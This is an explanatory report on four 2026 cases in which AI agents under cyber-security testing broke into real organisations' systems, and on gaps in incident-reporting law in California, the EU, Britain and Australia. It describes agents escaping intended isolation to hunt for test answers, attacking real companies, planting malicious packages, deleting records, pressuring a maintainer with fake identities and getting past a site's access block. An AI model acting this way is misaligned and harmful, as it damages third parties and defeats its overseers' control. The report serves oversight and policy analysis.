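In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. American guidance on incident response calls these control incidents, because nobody had asked the agents to attack those organisations. By the end of September, enough was known about four cases to show who noticed the break-in, how long the victims waited to be told and whether any public body could act. In three of the cases a company was testing or training its own models, and in the fourth Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running the test.

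### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyber attacks. It had also tried to cut the models off from the open internet. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents found a way online and looked for the answers to the test. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might have the answers. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local.

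Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they reached internal data and credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts. It made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then the company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were.

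OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to credentials that the agents had collected. On 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day.

OpenAI had missed two earlier chances. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected odd activity. Staff traced it to the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, another alert showed that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, tightened its controls and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The monitoring had detected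 the problems, but staff did not respond to the alerts adequately.

During its response, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. A national cyber agency would do better to arrange such access, or have its own capable model ready, before an attack.

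Public bodies mostly acted after the companies had published. California's attorney general announced an investigation. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee is examining the case, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September and called its decision to continue testing "reckless". Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the most detailed outside review, on terms agreed with OpenAI. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated.

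### Claude models in third-party systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. The search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

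One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the model's fictional target, and got into a database. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

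Anthropic later corrected this account. It had missed a group of test records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which nobody found for about seven months. Anthropic (2026) then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it now found that Claude had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet. The model that stopped may have done so by chance, because it usually carried on when researchers reran it from the same point.

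The later account also mentions that one model deleted records, which the July post left out. Governments should therefore treat a developer's first report as provisional. A quick report is still useful, because a victim can change its passwords without knowing why the agent attacked.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with an initial term of eight weeks. The agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, had to agree to the terms of its own investigation.

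### The British institute's own test

AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to solve a cyber security challenge. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as was common in such tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it.

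The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. Some tasks were also set up wrongly, which made them appear impossible to complete within the rules.

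The timing suggests another weakness, in how developers and testers share warnings. The agents began this activity four days after OpenAI announced a similar breakout. Anthropic had halted its own cyber tests on 23 July but did not publish its reasons until a week later. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A confidential channel for developers and testers to warn each other might have prompted it to do so sooner.

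Before publishing, AISI warned GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also searched old test records, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour. On 23 October it published a follow-up on why the model had behaved this way. Anthropic studied the same model by replaying the incident in which the model had uploaded the malicious package. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions might not be enough, so controls are also needed in the network.

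### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics site

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines when the Medicare statistics site, run by the Australian government agency Services Australia, refused some of its requests. The agent got round the block, opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

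The site holds aggregate figures on health care use, and ministers said it contained no patient histories or bank details. Early reports suggested that the agent might have affected three other government sites. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that officials later described its contact with those sites as authorised access to public information.

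OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, on 11 August, and another 30 to tell Australia, which it did by emailing a public inbox for vulnerability reports. Services Australia took five days to pass the email to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

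The government set up a task force to investigate the breach and check whether its network security is adequate. The investigation will also cover why the government's systems failed to detect the agent (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). In public, Albanese mostly criticized OpenAI's delay, but that delay would have mattered much less if Services Australia had spotted the intrusion in June.

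| Case | Time from intrusion to detection | Who disclosed it | Was reporting required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | A few days (Hugging Face); about eight days (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Not under California's AI law, according to the state |
| Claude models, third-party systems | Up to about seven months | Anthropic | Not under California's AI law, according to Mission Local |
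| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, British test | Up to three days | AISI | No known duty |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare statistics | 54 days (OpenAI); Australia did not detect it | Australian government, after OpenAI's email | No known duty on OpenAI |

No national cyber agency was the first to notice any of these intrusions. Hugging Face was the only victim known to have detected one without outside help, and it had its own AI tools for detecting intrusions.

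### Why the reporting laws did not apply

California's AI law, SB 53, makes developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. An official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold".

The reason is the definition, which New York and Illinois also use. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach arguably involved this kind of deception outside such a test, but the higher risk of catastrophe is harder to show because the damage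 was limited.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions until someone has investigated it, and that reports are meant to provide that information. They would require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before any harm occurs, including those involving models that only the developer's staff use. They also want regulators to be able to demand details, because current laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

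The emergency office replies that the law was never meant to require reports of every cyber security incident at an AI company. That concern is reasonable, since a regulator with few staff could receive more reports than it can read, as some open-source maintainers do. Arnold and Llerena propose asking for urgent reports only in the most serious cases and periodic summaries of the rest. OpenAI, which opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

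The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity. The deadline for a cyber security breach is five days. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

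OpenAI used this system to file a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki in May, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But nobody has explained which duty required the report, given that the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The AI Act's duties also begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

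Existing criminal law may offer another route. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing the laws against breaking into computers. But these offences usually require that a person meant to gain access, and OpenAI says it did not intend its models' actions. Prosecutors might have a stronger case against a company that had seen the warnings and carried on.

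### Britain's plan to cover AI incidents

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services, large data centres and IT suppliers to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. The duty falls on the organisation attacked. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital trust, the trust would have to report the breach if it noticed, but the agent's developer would not. In the Australian case, the developer knew about the breach but the victim did not.

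Ministers may add AI risks to the bill, including near misses as well as serious incidents. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as the attack that the open-source maintainer stopped. The ministers' general case is Narayan's argument about meaningful control, but AISI gave a more practical reason for publishing its own near miss, that others could learn from it and adjust.

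Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the October plans put no obligation on developers. Her objection still holds, because the government has only promised to explore a duty to report, which leaves reporting voluntary. The government can fairly answer that the bill already creates regulators' powers and a reporting system, so adding AI to it should be quicker than starting again. But it will still be slow, because the bill is in the House of Lords and enforcement is not expected before 2028.

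The plan's value will depend on whom it binds and when its reporting deadline starts to run. If a British version copied the EU's five-day deadline and counted from the day a developer discovers a breach, Australia would have heard from OpenAI by 16 August, 25 days earlier than it did, but the rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked. A duty to report near misses could have done more in the Hugging Face case. A report due five days after the first alert would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the agents broke in. Officials would still have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop testing.

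### A proposal for a full incident regime

In 2025 Alejandro Ortega published *A Proposal for an Incident Regime That Tracks and Counters Threats to National Security Posed by AI Systems*. It was written for the United States and borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The regime has three phases:

1. The government defines what counts as an AI incident, and a developer prepares a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model, setting out why the model is safe enough to deploy.
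2. The developer notifies a government agency when an incident occurs.
3. The agency takes part in changing the developer's security and safety procedures so that the incident does not happen again.

The third phase goes beyond a reporting duty and addresses the point where OpenAI's response failed. OpenAI decided alone that its fixes of 5 and 6 July were good enough to resume testing. An agency with a say in that decision might have asked for proof that agents could no longer reach the internet. But it would have needed staff who could assess that proof, and few governments have such staff outside their testing institutes and intelligence agencies.

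But the regime covers incidents after deployment, and all four cases happened while someone was testing or training a model, so it would probably have missed them. To catch such cases, the first phase would have to apply as soon as a developer gives a powerful model tools and a possible route to the internet, which would bring much more of a company's private research under government supervision. Developers would object to the delay and the risk of leaks, but these cases make it harder for them to argue that a model can't harm outsiders before its release.

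### How often the safeguards held

Case reports are useful for showing where protections failed. Most of the weak points here were mundane: an internet connection that should have been closed, an alert that staff did not act on, and an email sent to the wrong inbox. Fixing them did not require any new scientific discovery.

The reports are much worse at showing how often the protection worked. Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, agents acted outside the rules in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. These rates are hard to compare because AISI counted failed attempts and deliberately left the internet open, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins and included many runs that may never have come close to reaching the internet.

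Comparing models within a single test is more reliable. In AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. Anthropic has since simulated part of its own incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic doubts how well the results carry over to the real world.

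The known cases also come from organisations that looked for them and published what they found. A criminal running an open-weight model will do neither, and a country with no reported incidents may have nobody checking. If Britain creates a duty to report near misses, it could ask developers how many runs they searched, how many had internet access and how many their controls stopped. Regulators could then calculate each developer's failure rate and see whether it was falling.
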